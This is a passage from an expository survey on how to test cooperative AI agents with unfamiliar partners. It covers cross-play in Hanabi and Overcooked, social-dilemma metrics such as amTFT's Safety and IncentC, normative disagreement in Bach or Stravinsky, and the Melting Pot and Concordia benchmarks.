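Ordinary training settles on action 1 or action 2, and both give a reward of 2 in self-play. If half the runs settle on each, agents paired from different runs get 2 half the time and −2 half the time, so they average 0. Action 3 always gives 1. With an entropy coefficient of 1.0, the learned policies were still split between actions 1 and 2, but with 1.2 they all favoured action 3.

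Forkel and colleagues prove that a high enough coefficient makes an idealised version of training reach the same policies from any starting point, so self-play and cross-play scores are equal. These policies may be too random to be useful, so the researchers have each agent always take its most probable action after training.

In Hanabi, this recipe produced nearly perfect cross-play between seeds with independent PPO, a standard method in which each agent learns from its own experience. The combination beat every earlier specialised method, including Other-Play. In Overcooked, the kitchen game, cross-play could still improve at a coefficient of 0.50, while no known earlier study used more than 0.1. Some of the poor cross-play scores in older papers may therefore reflect a setting that researchers had not thought to vary.

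The recipe failed in Yokai, a newer benchmark proposed as an alternative to Hanabi. When the coefficient was high enough for all seeds to learn the same policy, that policy was extremely poor. Agreement between seeds is also easier to achieve than good teamwork in general, since it only requires every training run to produce the same policy. A partner trained with a different method may have learned a different one.

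Even agents from the same method could differ if separate engineers wrote the code. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested this with Other-Play in Yokai. They built 22 versions by varying the network type, the learning-rate schedule, the discount factor and other details, and trained each with eight seeds. Half the versions had self-play scores below 5, and they discarded these. For the remaining 11, the average cross-play scores were:

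- 4.89 between seeds of the same version, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.61 to 5.17
- 4.85 between different versions, with an interval from 4.75 to 4.94

Changing the code had no measurable effect, which supports the usual practice of testing agents only with partners trained from other seeds of the same implementation. However, one research group wrote all the versions. Independent teams might interpret the description of Other-Play differently, and that could affect the results more than a different learning-rate schedule. Wolski and colleagues also note that they tested only one game, one underlying training algorithm and one coordination method.

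Wolski and colleagues treat error bars more carefully than most earlier papers do. Eight seeds give 28 possible pairs, but pairs that share a seed are not independent, and at most four pairs can be chosen with no seed in common. In one version, three of the eight seeds were weak, and 18 of the 28 pairs included at least one of them. Treating the 28 scores as independent would make the error bar much too narrow. To avoid this, they use each seed in only one pairing per version, a method they take from Forkel and colleagues.

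### Joining a team of strangers

The tests so far mostly concern zero-shot coordination, in which the agents share a learning method. In ad hoc teamwork, an agent joins teammates whose designers may have used any method and may not have planned for unfamiliar partners. The agent usually has to work out what its teammates can do as it plays.

*N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* studies teams in which several members may be newcomers. It first compares teams from a single training run of an algorithm (self-play, or "matched seeds") with teams that mix agents from different runs of the same algorithm (cross-play, or "mismatched seeds"). Matched teams generally earned more. But the researchers selected tasks where this difference was significant and dropped several others, including two StarCraft battles between equal forces, so the comparison shows that incompatible teams exist but doesn't measure how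 common they are.

They then mixed algorithms. For a team of five, they combined one to four agents from one team with the rest from another and averaged the results. These are the scores for QMIX, the popular algorithm from the benchmarks discussed earlier:

| Task | With its own team | With four other algorithms | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predator-Prey, 3 predators | 23.30 | 4.35 | 81% |
| StarCraft, 5 against 6 | 17.94 | 11.10 | 38% |
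| StarCraft, 8 against 9 | 19.81 | 16.83 | 15% |
| StarCraft, 10 against 11 | 19.88 | 18.28 | 8% |

The loss falls as the StarCraft teams grow. Perhaps a few members who behave oddly do less harm in a large team, but three tasks are too few to establish this. The Predator-Prey self-play score is also uncertain by almost nine points either way.

Cross-play scores can exceed self-play scores. In a battle of three against five, agents trained with the algorithm VDN scored 9.88 when teamed with each other and 19.37 when mixed with agents that had learned to adapt to varied teammates. A cross-play score depends on both partners' abilities, so a high score may be due mostly to the partner.

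The number of newcomers also matters, as a small game from the same paper shows. Three agents each choose 0 or 1, and the team wins if exactly one of them chooses 1. The existing teammates choose 1 with probability 1/3. A single newcomer with two such teammates wins 4/9 of the time whatever it does, so every policy passes a test with one newcomer. Two newcomers with one such teammate can win 2/3 of the time if one always chooses 0 and the other always chooses 1, because the team then wins whenever the existing teammate chooses 0.

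In the experiment, the best possible returns were about 33.3 with one newcomer and 50 with two. A method trained with one newcomer at a time scored 33.4 when it controlled one newcomer, but only 22.5 when it controlled two. A version trained with varying numbers of newcomers scored 48.9 with two. Testing the first method with only one newcomer would not have revealed the problem.

### Choosing the test partners

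No set of test partners covers everything an agent might meet, and each common choice leaves a different gap:

| Test partners | Main attraction | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Other seeds | They already exist | Habits that all runs of the method share |
| Other algorithms | Their conventions differ more | Styles that reward-maximising training rarely produces |
| Scripted agents | The tester knows exactly what they do | Partners who adapt, and behaviour nobody thought to script |
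| Partners generated for diversity | They cover many styles cheaply | Styles outside the generator's list |
| Imitations of people | They are cheap and repeatable | How people react to an unusual partner |
| People | They are the partners many agents will have | Rare situations, if the sample is small |

Comparisons between algorithms can also be unfair. Some methods train an agent with a population of self-play agents, which gives them an advantage if the test partners are self-play agents too. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) paired models from different methods on five kitchen layouts, and its own method did best both with its own agents and with those from other methods. But it rescales the scores so that the highest reward on each layout counts as 1, which gives a ranking but doesn't show whether even the best pair delivered many soups.

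*Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) shows what score to expect in a human test by giving the agents' task to human experts, who had each played Hanabi for more than 500 hours. The experts and two AI agents played with a varied group of unfamiliar people under random usernames, and the agents paused before difficult moves so that their speed wouldn't give them away. Both agents outscored the experts overall, but the experts had a clear lead when their partners were also experts, so the choice of partners can reverse the result. However, each group played few games and the errors are large.

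Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, offer a cheaper substitute for human partners in two- and three-player Hanabi. They trained agents on a large set of human games to imitate people. Researchers can test their own agents with these imitations through a hosted service but cannot download them, which makes it harder to train for the test. The team also released only 3,079 human games to encourage methods that need little human data. Scores are repeatable, but how informative they are depends on how accurately the agents imitate people.

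### Partners generated for diversity

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ZSC-Eval*, generate test partners by giving them different preferences. Each partner receives the reward

$$r_w(s,a) = r(s,a) + w \cdot \phi(s,a)$$

where $r$ is the ordinary team reward, $\phi$ records which events have just happened, such as picking up a plate, and the weights $w$ state how much this partner likes or dislikes each event. One cook might love fetching plates and another might avoid it. All of them still earn the team reward, so they have some reason to cooperate. Wang and colleagues train each partner alongside a second agent that receives only the team reward and learns an approximate best response to it.

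Many of these partners call for the same response. A cook who prefers handling plates and one who avoids onions might both need a teammate who fetches onions. Wang and colleagues therefore select partners whose *best responses* differ. They describe each best response by how often each event occurs, compute the similarity between every two responses, and look for a set whose similarity matrix has a large determinant. If each response is scaled to unit length, the determinant is 0 when two responses are identical and 1 when no two share any events. They also add earlier, less skilled versions of the selected partners.

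Their score, Best-Response Proximity, divides the agent's payoff with each partner by what the best response earns with the same partner. Suppose the best response earns 200 with a skilled partner and 20 with a clumsy one:

| | With the skilled partner | With the clumsy partner | Mean payoff | Mean proximity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 160 | 4 | 82 | 0.5 |
| Agent B | 140 | 18 | 79 | 0.8 |

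Agent A has the higher mean payoff, but agent B gets much closer to the best possible payoff with each partner. Dividing each payoff by the best possible one stops skilled partners from dominating the average. However, if training finds only a poor approximation of the best response, the ratio will be too high and the agent will look better than it is.

To validate the partners, Wang and colleagues ranked five training methods with people and with several kinds of artificial partner on two Overcooked layouts. The table gives the rank correlation with the human results, where 1 means the same order:

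| Test partners | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| ZSC-Eval | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Imitations of people | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Self-play agents | 0.70 | 0.10 |

This evidence is encouraging but limited. With only five methods, swapping two adjacent methods in the ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.9. Self-play also ranked last with every kind of partner, so the rankings differ only in the order of the other four methods.

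The choice of task matters as much as the choice of partners. On two of the older Overcooked layouts, where the cooks share few resources, self-play agents did well with unfamiliar partners and the methods' scores barely differed. But in a football task with three attackers and a keeper, self-play scored 0.20 and the other methods scored between 0.66 and 0.81. In Overcooked, the methods also fell further short of the best response with skilled partners than with moderately skilled ones, which an average over all partners would hide.

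### Unit tests for rare failures

Best-Response Proximity can also hide an agent's failures with some partners. Wang and colleagues average only the middle half of the scores, which makes the result more stable. With 20 partners, an agent could therefore fail completely with five of them without lowering its score. The researchers recommend reporting the range of the middle half to show the spread, but this leaves out the same five partners.

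In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (2021), Knott, Carroll and colleagues proposed a more direct way to find such failures. They borrowed unit testing from software engineering, where a programmer checks one small piece of behaviour at a time. The tester looks for unusual situations and unusual partner behaviour, sets each one up, and checks whether the agent responds sensibly. As Wang and colleagues summarise the argument, an agent's average reward in training or validation does not reflect how robust it is.

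Suppose one cook earns 100 in 98% of episodes but nothing in the other 2%, because it freezes whenever its partner stands still in the corridor. Its average is 98, so it ranks above a second cook that always earns 97, whatever its partner does. A unit test can detect the freezing by starting an episode with a motionless partner in the corridor and a finished soup on the stove. A cook passes if it delivers the soup by another route within, say, 60 steps, which the first cook never does.

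Unit tests also help with diagnosis, because a failed test shows the situation in which an agent did badly, while a low cross-play score shows only that a pair did badly. But somebody must think of each situation and decide what counts as a sensible response. For example, a cook that waits 30 steps for its partner to move might be responding sensibly or might be stuck. Passed tests also can't predict the average payoff, because they don't measure how often each situation occurs.

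### Could designers simply agree on a convention?

A sceptic might object that low cross-play scores only show that agents have learned different arbitrary conventions. British and French drivers keep to different sides of the road, but nobody thinks this makes them incompetent. On this view, if designers can agree on a convention in advance, a test that forbids them to do so measures an artificial problem.

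The objection is sometimes right. In the matching game, an agreement to choose A raises the cross-play score from 0.5 to 1. Conventions are valuable in complex games too. In three-player Hanabi, OBL level 1, which avoids them, scores about 3.5 points less in self-play than Other-Play. A firm that controls every agent, or an industry with an enforceable standard, would be foolish to give up those points. Either should test whether each new agent follows the standard.

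But agreement requires designers to know in advance which situations need a convention. Hu and colleagues give the example of firms whose cars meet in new traffic situations every day. The firms can't settle every case beforehand, but they could agree on a *learning rule* that leads separately trained cars to compatible behaviour. Hu and colleagues propose Other-Play as that rule and prove that, if one designer uses it, the other can't do better with a different rule, provided that nothing outside the game distinguishes the interchangeable options. Forkel and colleagues note that a game can have several incompatible Other-Play solutions, so agreeing on the rule may not be enough.

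A neural network's conventions are also hard to write down. To understand the SAD agents' hints, Hu and colleagues had to tabulate how agents responded to each of their partner's actions over 1,000 games, and the table covered only responses to the move just before. Human partners would then have to learn the conventions. The board game players received no explanation, so their scores don't show how well they could have done with one. A designer who plans to teach users a convention should teach it to the participants before the test.

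A tester can check how much of a cross-play loss a simple agreement would remove. In Hanabi, there are 5! = 120 ways to relabel the colours. The tester can try each one on one of the agents, choose the one that gives the best score, and then measure the pair's score with it on new games. If the score returns to the self-play level, the two training runs differed only in which colour meant what. If it stays low, something else caused the loss, perhaps a code that doesn't depend on colour names or an agent that can't cope with unfamiliar situations. The tester should report this score alongside the ordinary cross-play score, because unfamiliar partners would have no agreed relabelling.

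## Testing cooperation when interests differ

In Hanabi or Overcooked, the team's score is enough to judge an agent, because whatever helps one player helps the other. Agents are harder to judge in mixed-motive games. An agent that always cooperates does very well with a copy of itself and very badly with a defector. An agent that always defects is hard to exploit, but it earns little with partners that would have cooperated in return. Even two cooperative agents may favor different divisions of the gains. A tester therefore needs some partners that cooperate, some that exploit the agent, and some that favor a different but reasonable division.

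### Three measures for social dilemmas

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, proposed three measures and tried them in two games. In Coins, two players move around a five-by-five board, and each has its own colour of coin. A player gains 1 for collecting any coin, but if it takes a coin of the other's colour, the other player loses 2. Their total reward is highest if both collect only their own colour. The other game is a version of Pong in which a player gains 1 for scoring a point and loses 2 for conceding one, so their total is highest if nobody scores.

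Agents that trained on the sum of both players' rewards learned to cooperate, and agents that trained on their own rewards learned to defect. Call these policies C and D. If $S_1(X,Y)$ and $S_2(X,Y)$ are the average payoffs of the first and second players when policy X meets policy Y, the measures are:

$$\text{SelfMatch}(X) = S_1(X,X)$$

$$\text{Safety}(X) = S_1(X,D) - S_1(D,D)$$

$$\text{IncentC}(X) = S_2(X,C) - S_2(X,D)$$

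SelfMatch is the payoff agent X earns when paired with a copy of itself. Safety is what X earns against a defector minus what another defector would earn against that defector, so a negative number means that the defector exploits X. IncentC is how much more X's partner earns by cooperating than by defecting.

Lerer and Peysakhovich designed a policy called approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT) to do well on all three. It begins by playing C. If its partner takes an action that C would not have chosen, amTFT simulates the game with that action and with the one C would have chosen, and records the partner's gain as a debit. Once the debits pass a threshold, amTFT plays D until the partner has lost more than it gained, then returns to C. Lerer and Peysakhovich compared amTFT with a "Grim" policy, which switches to D forever after any action that C would not have chosen.

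These are the Coins results, with each policy's payoffs against three partners on the left:

| Policy | With C | With D | With amTFT | SelfMatch | Safety | IncentC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 68 | −56 | 65 | 68 | −58 | −41 |
| D | 109 | 2 | 32 | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| amTFT | 69 | −14 | 63 | 63 | −16 | 33 |
| Grim | 109 | 2 | 33 | 2 | 0 | −59 |

Safety and IncentC are each the difference between two payoffs. For example, amTFT earns −14 against a defector, while a defector earns 2 against another defector, so amTFT's Safety is −16. A cooperator earns 65 with amTFT and a defector earns 32, so amTFT's IncentC is 33.

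C scores highest when paired with a copy of itself, but a defector can exploit it badly. amTFT scores 5 points less than C with a copy, but loses far less to a defector, and it is the only policy whose partner scores more by cooperating than by defecting. Grim behaves almost exactly like D because even harmless differences, such as taking another route to the same coin, make it start defecting.

The Pong figures are less reliable. The paper reports a Safety of −1 and an IncentC of 2.5 for amTFT, but the payoffs in its tournament table give a Safety of −4 (−11 − (−7)) and an IncentC of 0 (−4 − (−4)). Rounding can't explain gaps this large. If the tournament table is right, a partner in Pong gained nothing by cooperating with amTFT instead of defecting.

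The Safety measure is also limited because it uses a single defector, which learned to play against another defector rather than against X. Lerer and Peysakhovich partly address this in Coins by training a new selfish learner against each frozen policy. The learner found ways to exploit C but learned to cooperate with amTFT. They tried the same test in Pong, but training was unstable.

A policy that bullies its partner can score well on IncentC, because the metric is only the difference between what the partner earns by cooperating and by defecting. Suppose one policy leaves a cooperator with 65 and a defector with 32, while another leaves them with 1 and −100. The second policy's IncentC is 101, about three times the first's 33, although a partner gains almost nothing by cooperating with it. Testers should therefore also report the cooperator's payoff.

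Finally, Lerer and Peysakhovich assume that all cooperative policies are compatible and divide the total in the same way. They acknowledge that without this assumption, agents would also have to coordinate on how to cooperate, but they do not address that problem.

### Cooperative agents that fail together

Stastny and colleagues dropped that assumption in their working draft. They used a repeated form of the Bach or Stravinsky game described earlier. The two players get 4 and 1 if both choose Bach, 2 each if both choose Stravinsky, and nothing if their choices differ. If they alternate together between Bach and Stravinsky, they average 3 and 1.5.

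They first trained agents with LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), an algorithm that had learned to cooperate in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. An ordinary learner adjusts its parameters $\theta_1$ to increase its own payoff $V_1$. A LOLA learner also considers how its adjustment will affect the other player's next learning step:

$$\theta_1 \leftarrow \theta_1 + \delta\,\nabla_{\theta_1}V_1 + \delta\eta\,(\nabla_{\theta_2}V_1)^{T}\,\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2$$

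Here $\delta$ and $\eta$ are step sizes. The middle term is the ordinary adjustment, and the last term favours changes that lead the other player to learn behaviour that benefits the first player.

In 40 training runs, nearly all the self-play results were close to one of three outcomes: always Bach, always Stravinsky, or alternating. All three are efficient, but different runs settled on different ones. Stastny and colleagues then drew 40 random pairs of players from different runs:

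| | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average in self-play | 2.69 | 1.34 |
| Average in cross-play | 1.30 | 0.70 |
| Security value | 1.33 | 0.67 |

The security values follow from the payoff table. Player 1 can guarantee an average of 4/3 by choosing Bach a third of the time, and player 2 can guarantee 2/3 by choosing Bach two thirds of the time. These cooperative agents therefore earned about as much with strangers, on average, as each could have guaranteed without cooperating. Each would have earned more by giving way completely, since player 1 gets 2 from always playing Stravinsky and player 2 gets 1 from always playing Bach.

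LOLA agents end up with different divisions by chance. Designers can also choose different ones deliberately. Stastny and colleagues built one version of amTFT whose cooperative policy maximises the total payoff, and another that also penalises inequality. They again used 40 runs:

| Pairing | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both maximise the total, same run | 3.97 | 1.01 |
| Both maximise the total, different runs | 3.87 | 0.97 |
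| Both penalise inequality, same run | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Both penalise inequality, different runs | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| One of each | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Agents of the same version succeed together, even when they come from different training runs, but agents of different versions earn nothing because one plays Bach and the other plays Stravinsky in every round. amTFT does not treat this as defection, because it records a debit only when the partner gains by departing from the plan, and here the partner loses too. As a result, neither agent punishes the other or changes its plan.

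*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up by many of the same researchers, reports that agents trained to maximise the total reward sometimes learned the equal division instead, and that the researchers discarded those runs. Had they kept them, agents with the same stated goal would presumably have sometimes failed to cooperate with each other.

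### What the Prisoner's Dilemma hides

These failures don't appear in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the working draft's version, the players get −1 each if both cooperate and −2 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3. Mutual cooperation gives the highest total (−2, compared with −3 or −4), the best payoff for the worse-off player, and equal payoffs. People who recommend different outcomes in Bach or Stravinsky would therefore recommend the same one here, and agents trained separately on their different rules would still be compatible.

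In the follow-up paper, LOLA agents from different runs all cooperated in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and cross-play generally succeeded in the ordinary Coins game too. A researcher who tested cross-play only on these games could easily conclude that the agents cooperate well with unfamiliar partners.

Symmetry also makes agreement easier in principle. Suppose one of the two outcomes of Bach or Stravinsky paid the players 3 and 2, and the other paid them 2 and 3. Choosing between these outcomes with a coin toss that both players can see would give each player 2.5 on average, and any impartial rule would select this method. But agents still have to learn to use the coin, and according to the follow-up paper, unmodified LOLA agents would probably fail in this version too.

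Some efficient divisions are less reasonable than others. The paper gives the example of two players choosing between payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11). The second division is efficient because the second player gets 1 more than in the first, but it has a lower total, more inequality and a lower payoff for the worse-off player. No impartial rule would choose it, so a tester can treat an agent that insists on it as uncooperative without deciding which of the reasonable rules is right.

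The follow-up paper turns this idea into a score. It lists the reasonable rules, calculates how well an outcome does by each of them, and keeps the best result:

$$\text{NormalizedScore}(\pi) = \max_{w} \frac{w(\pi) - w(\pi^d)}{\max_{\pi'} w(\pi') - w(\pi^d)}$$

Here $w$ is a rule for valuing outcomes, $\pi$ is the pair of policies under test, and $\pi^d$ is what happens when cooperation fails. Suppose the two rules are the total payoff and the worse-off player's payoff, and both players get 0 if cooperation fails. Payoffs of 4 and 1 score 5/5 = 1 by the first rule, and payoffs of 2 and 2 score 2/2 = 1 by the second. Payoffs of 1.30 and 0.70 score 2/5 = 0.40 by the first and 0.70/2 = 0.35 by the second, so their overall score is the larger value, 0.40.

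The score lets a tester compare different games without choosing a single rule, but it doesn't show which player gave way. An agent that always insists on its preferred division and one that always yields would both score 1 when they meet, so readers also need both players' payoffs.

### The price of flexibility

An obvious remedy is to build agents that accept any reasonable division. The working draft tests this with a simple protocol. Before the game, each agent announces which rules it accepts. If the lists overlap, the agents follow a rule drawn at random from the overlap. If they don't, each follows the rule that suits it best. The table shows the payoffs, player 1's first:

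| Player 1 accepts | Player 2 accepts total only | Player 2 accepts equality only | Player 2 accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total only | 4, 1 | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| Equality only | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Either | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

If both players are flexible, player 1 gets 3 and player 2 gets 1.5. But player 1 can get 4 from a flexible player 2 by accepting only the rule that maximises the total, and player 2 can get 2 from a flexible player 1 by accepting only equality. If both insist on their preferred rule, both get 0. This resembles Chicken, where M-Qubed and PCM(S) could be bullied. In a pure coordination game, where neither player cares which outcome they choose, accepting every rule doesn't lower a player's payoff.

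Being exploitable is less serious here than in Coins. In this table, a flexible player 1 always gets at least 2 and a flexible player 2 at least 1, both above their security values. A flexible agent may have to accept the less favourable division, but it still gains from the agreement, whereas an agent that insists on its preferred rule may get nothing. Flexibility seems worthwhile with only two rules on the list. It becomes riskier with a longer list, because a partner can pick whichever rule favours it most.

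The follow-up paper argues that some trade-off is unavoidable. Suppose player 1's policy belongs to an equilibrium that gives player 1 a payoff of 4 and player 2 a payoff of 1, while player 2's policy belongs to one that gives a payoff of 2 to each. Player 1 can get at most 2 against this player 2, because that is what a best response gets in the second equilibrium. Likewise, player 2 can get at most 1 against this player 1. Their total is therefore at most 3, which is less than either equilibrium gives. To do better, at least one of them must reward a partner for insisting on the equilibrium that partner prefers, and a partner who knows this has a reason to insist.

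Flexible agents still greatly improved cooperation in experiments. Stastny and Lyzhov's team modified Coins so that two coins appear at once. One can be collected only by both players together and benefits one of them more, while a single player can collect the other. Players maximise their total reward by always collecting the shared coin. Under a rule that penalises inequality, the disadvantaged player can sometimes take the other coin instead.

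When the first agent maximised the total and the second penalised inequality, their normalised score was 0.12. Making the second agent flexible raised it to 0.69, and making the first flexible raised it to 0.91. But the two inflexible agents scored 0.92 when they swapped roles, probably because the advantaged player was now willing to let its partner take extra coins, and the partner didn't try to take any. A tester who tries each pairing in only one arrangement of an asymmetric game could therefore miss the failure.

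### Melting Pot

The experiments described so far involve two players and a handful of policies. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduces a much larger test, with 21 games for two to sixteen players and over 80 test scenarios. Some games are competitive or purely cooperative, but many are mixed-motive.

Each scenario combines a game, called a substrate, with a background population of held-out co-players. Researchers can train their agents in the game for as long as they like, but never with the background population. At test time, they freeze the agents and place some of them (the focal players) in a group with background players. The main score is the average payoff of the focal players.

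Leibo and colleagues explain the design with the example of a firm that makes self-driving cars. The firm doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or the majority, so it needs to test both situations:

- In resident mode, focal players are the majority. This tests whether their cooperation survives a few strangers.
- In visitor mode, they are the minority, and often have to recognise and follow the conventions of the others.
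- In universalisation mode, there are no background players. Every player uses a copy of the same policy, which reveals agents that rely on others to do a different job.

To create the co-players, designers choose a behaviour and rewards that should produce it, then train a bot on those rewards. For more complicated behaviour, they link several trained behaviours with a short program. In Clean Up, for example, players pick berries that stop growing if nobody cleans the river, and one bot cleans only when others do. The designers then watch each bot for 10 to 30 episodes and reject it if it does not behave as intended.

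Leibo and colleagues tested three learning algorithms, A3C, V-MPO and OPRE. They trained each once with "selfish" agents, which maximised their own reward, and once with "prosocial" agents, which maximised the group's average reward. They left out prosocial training for zero-sum games, where the average is always zero. Overall, the prosocial agents scored lower in the test scenarios. In versions of Bach or Stravinsky and Stag Hunt, prosocial A3C and OPRE agents matched the selfish ones in self-play but did much worse with the held-out co-players. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to the prosocial agents having met only cooperators in training, so that they never learned to deal with defectors.

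Clean Up was an exception in that only prosocial agents learned to do significantly better than random, presumably because a selfish agent has little reason to clean a river for everyone else. Training on the group's reward can therefore be necessary for agents to learn to cooperate at all, but it doesn't teach them when to stop cooperating.

The overall result also doesn't make a simple case for selfish training. A shared reward makes learning harder, because an agent receives credit for what others do and may learn to do very little, so some of the low scores may reflect poor training rather than exploitation. The main score also leaves out the payoffs of the background players, who earned more on average when they were with prosocial agents. An agent that gives up 2 points so that a stranger gains 10 gets a lower score. Leibo and colleagues report the background players' payoffs as a secondary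 measure, and a firm whose cars share the road with the public should probably give them considerable weight.

The evidence for any single game is also limited, because each version of each algorithm was trained only once per game. Scores run from 0 for the worst agent tested to 1 for the best, so adding a stronger agent can lower the other agents' scores. *Beyond the high score* (2025) describes a more stable scale for a later contest, which uses fixed baselines from *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), the second version of the suite. A score above 1 on this scale means that the entry beat the best baseline, regardless of how other entries performed.

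### Concordia and language-model agents

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) applied the Melting Pot procedure to agents that act through language. In Concordia, a text simulation, agents describe what they want to do, and a language model acting as game master decides what happens. The results come from a 2024 contest with 197 participants and final entries from 25 teams.

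The five settings were haggling over fruit, choosing a pub with friends, organising a strike, negotiating an alliance between villages, and a reality show in which contestants play games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. All entries used the same small language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. Entrants wrote only the surrounding program, which handled tasks such as memory, calculations and prompts. The contest therefore compared these programs, and its scores are poor evidence of what today's much stronger models can do.

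Entrants developed their agents on public scenarios, and the organisers then tested the agents on 14 held-out ones, in resident and visitor modes. The background players included naive altruists, stubborn characters and conditional cooperators, which the organisers wrote to resemble common human behaviour. They designed most scenarios so that an agent could do well only by finding mutual gains. This mostly avoids the problem of choosing between fair divisions, because the organisers decided in advance what counted as cooperating. A few scenarios tested whether agents could protect themselves from uncooperative co-players.

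The average score was 0.426, on a scale from the lowest possible score in each scenario to the highest. Only five entries did significantly better than the organisers' baseline, a "rational agent". Agents did worse in scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Each of these requirements lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points.

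Several participants reported that their agents had scored much higher on the public scenarios. Smith and colleagues suggest that the entries may have overfitted to those scenarios, so the low scores may not reflect a basic limit on how well language models can cooperate. The language model also sometimes produced irrelevant text, which lowers a score whether or not the agent is willing to cooperate.

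The benchmark *CoopEval* (2026) studies mechanisms for sustaining cooperation in social dilemmas. It tries every assignment of the tested language models to the player positions and repeats each three times, for more than 50,000 decisions in total. One of its measures is a model's average payoff across all the cross-play pairings, so each model is both scored and used as a partner to test the others. The benchmark has no held-out co-players, and adding or removing a model could change the ranking of the rest.

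*M3-BENCH* (2026) uses 24 mixed-motive games to examine what agents do, how they reason and what they say to each other. The best models achieved better outcomes than people, but people were much more consistent across actions, reasoning and messages. This could matter for cooperation, because a partner who relies on an agent's messages needs them to match its actions.

### Who chooses the co-players?

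*CoopEval* slightly overstates the case when it says that in games of this kind one can measure an agent only relative to a population. A security value is a fixed reference point that doesn't depend on who else is in the test, although no such reference point gives an overall score for cooperation.

The earlier example of cautious and bold partners showed that the mix of partners can change a ranking. Lerer and Peysakhovich's Coins results show the same with trained agents. The table gives the average payoffs of the same three policies with three different sets of test partners:

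| Test partners | C | D | amTFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third each of C, D and amTFT | 25.7 | 47.7 | 39.3 |
| Half D, half amTFT | 4.5 | 17.0 | 24.5 |
| amTFT only | 65.0 | 32.0 | 63.0 |

Each policy ranks first with one of the three mixes of partners. Defection wins if a third of the partners are unconditional cooperators, because it can exploit them. amTFT wins if half the partners defect and the other half retaliate. Unconditional cooperation wins narrowly if every partner retaliates against defection, because no partner exploits it.

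A tester who also recorded the partners' payoffs would hardly call the defector the best cooperator. In the first set, the defector has the highest score, but its partners average −22.7, while amTFT's partners average 53.3.

The Concordia contest contains a real example of a ranking that changed with the co-players. In the first stage, agents met the organisers' held-out characters. The five best entries then played each other and the baseline. Smith and colleagues rated the agents with Elo, a system based on pairwise wins and losses:

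| Agent | With the organisers' co-players | Among the finalists |
|---|---|---|
| in2ai_megamind | 1588 | 1433 |
| fluffy_fluffyagent | 1577 | 1538 |
| SSCT_super_agent | 1566 | 1476 |
| taehun_cgcal | 1564 | 1561 |
| hgyun_loss_aversion_agent | 1562 | 1533 |
| Rational agent (baseline) | 1477 | 1459 |

The agent that led the first stage came last in the final, below the baseline, and the agent that had been fourth won. Some of this may be chance. In the first stage, the leader was only 24 Elo points ahead of the eventual winner, which on the usual scale means winning about 53% of comparisons. In the final, the winner was 128 points ahead of the first-stage leader, which means winning about 68%. Three other ranking methods also put the winner first, but they placed the first-stage leader fourth out of six instead of last.

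The ranking from the final isn't necessarily more accurate than the one from the first stage. The finalists were a narrow group because they had all qualified by doing well with the organisers' characters. The first-stage ranking might be a better guide to choosing an agent that has to deal with stubborn or naive people. An agent that haggles in a public marketplace needs different test partners from one that trades only with other firms' agents.

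Where possible, designers should not choose the co-players used to test their own agents, because they may unintentionally favour the behaviour they trained for. Even an independently chosen set becomes less useful once developers can train on it. Melting Pot's bots and Concordia's contest scenarios are now public, so only the rules stop later developers from doing so.

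## Testing against the worst co-player

A set of held-out co-players can reveal only the weaknesses that its designers happened to cover. In a worst-case test, the tester searches for the co-player that harms the agent most. The tester must still decide what this co-player may do and what score counts as good, and both decisions depend on the kind of game.

### What counts as the worst case

For two-player zero-sum games, the measure is exploitability, introduced earlier. If $v_2$ is the second player's average payoff when both play optimally, the exploitability of the first player's policy $\pi_1$ is

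$$\max_{\sigma} U_2(\pi_1, \sigma) - v_2$$

Suppose a player of Rock-Paper-Scissors throws rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always throws paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, so it averages 0.25. The opponent would average 0 against optimal play, so the player's exploitability is 0.25.

Common-payoff games need another reference point, because a saboteur can ruin almost any policy. *Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Value Decomposition* (Phan, Belzner and colleagues, 2021) simulates a factory in which agents complete tasks at machines. In the four-agent version, a hostile agent can block the entry path and keep its teammates out. Every policy then scores badly, so the raw payoff hardly distinguishes good teammates from poor ones.

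One possible reference point is the security value. An agent that has settled on A in the matching game falls 0.5 short of it. But if a saboteur can hold any agent close to the lowest possible payoff, the security value is also close to that payoff, and nearly every policy passes the test.

Another is regret, which compares the agent with the best response to the same partner:

$$R(\pi, \sigma) = \max_{\pi'} U(\pi', \sigma) - U(\pi, \sigma)$$

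Here is an invented example with a cook and three partners:

| Partner | Agent's payoff | Best response's payoff | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks the only stove | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Works slowly | 60 | 100 | 40 |
| Uses an unfamiliar route | 20 | 200 | 180 |

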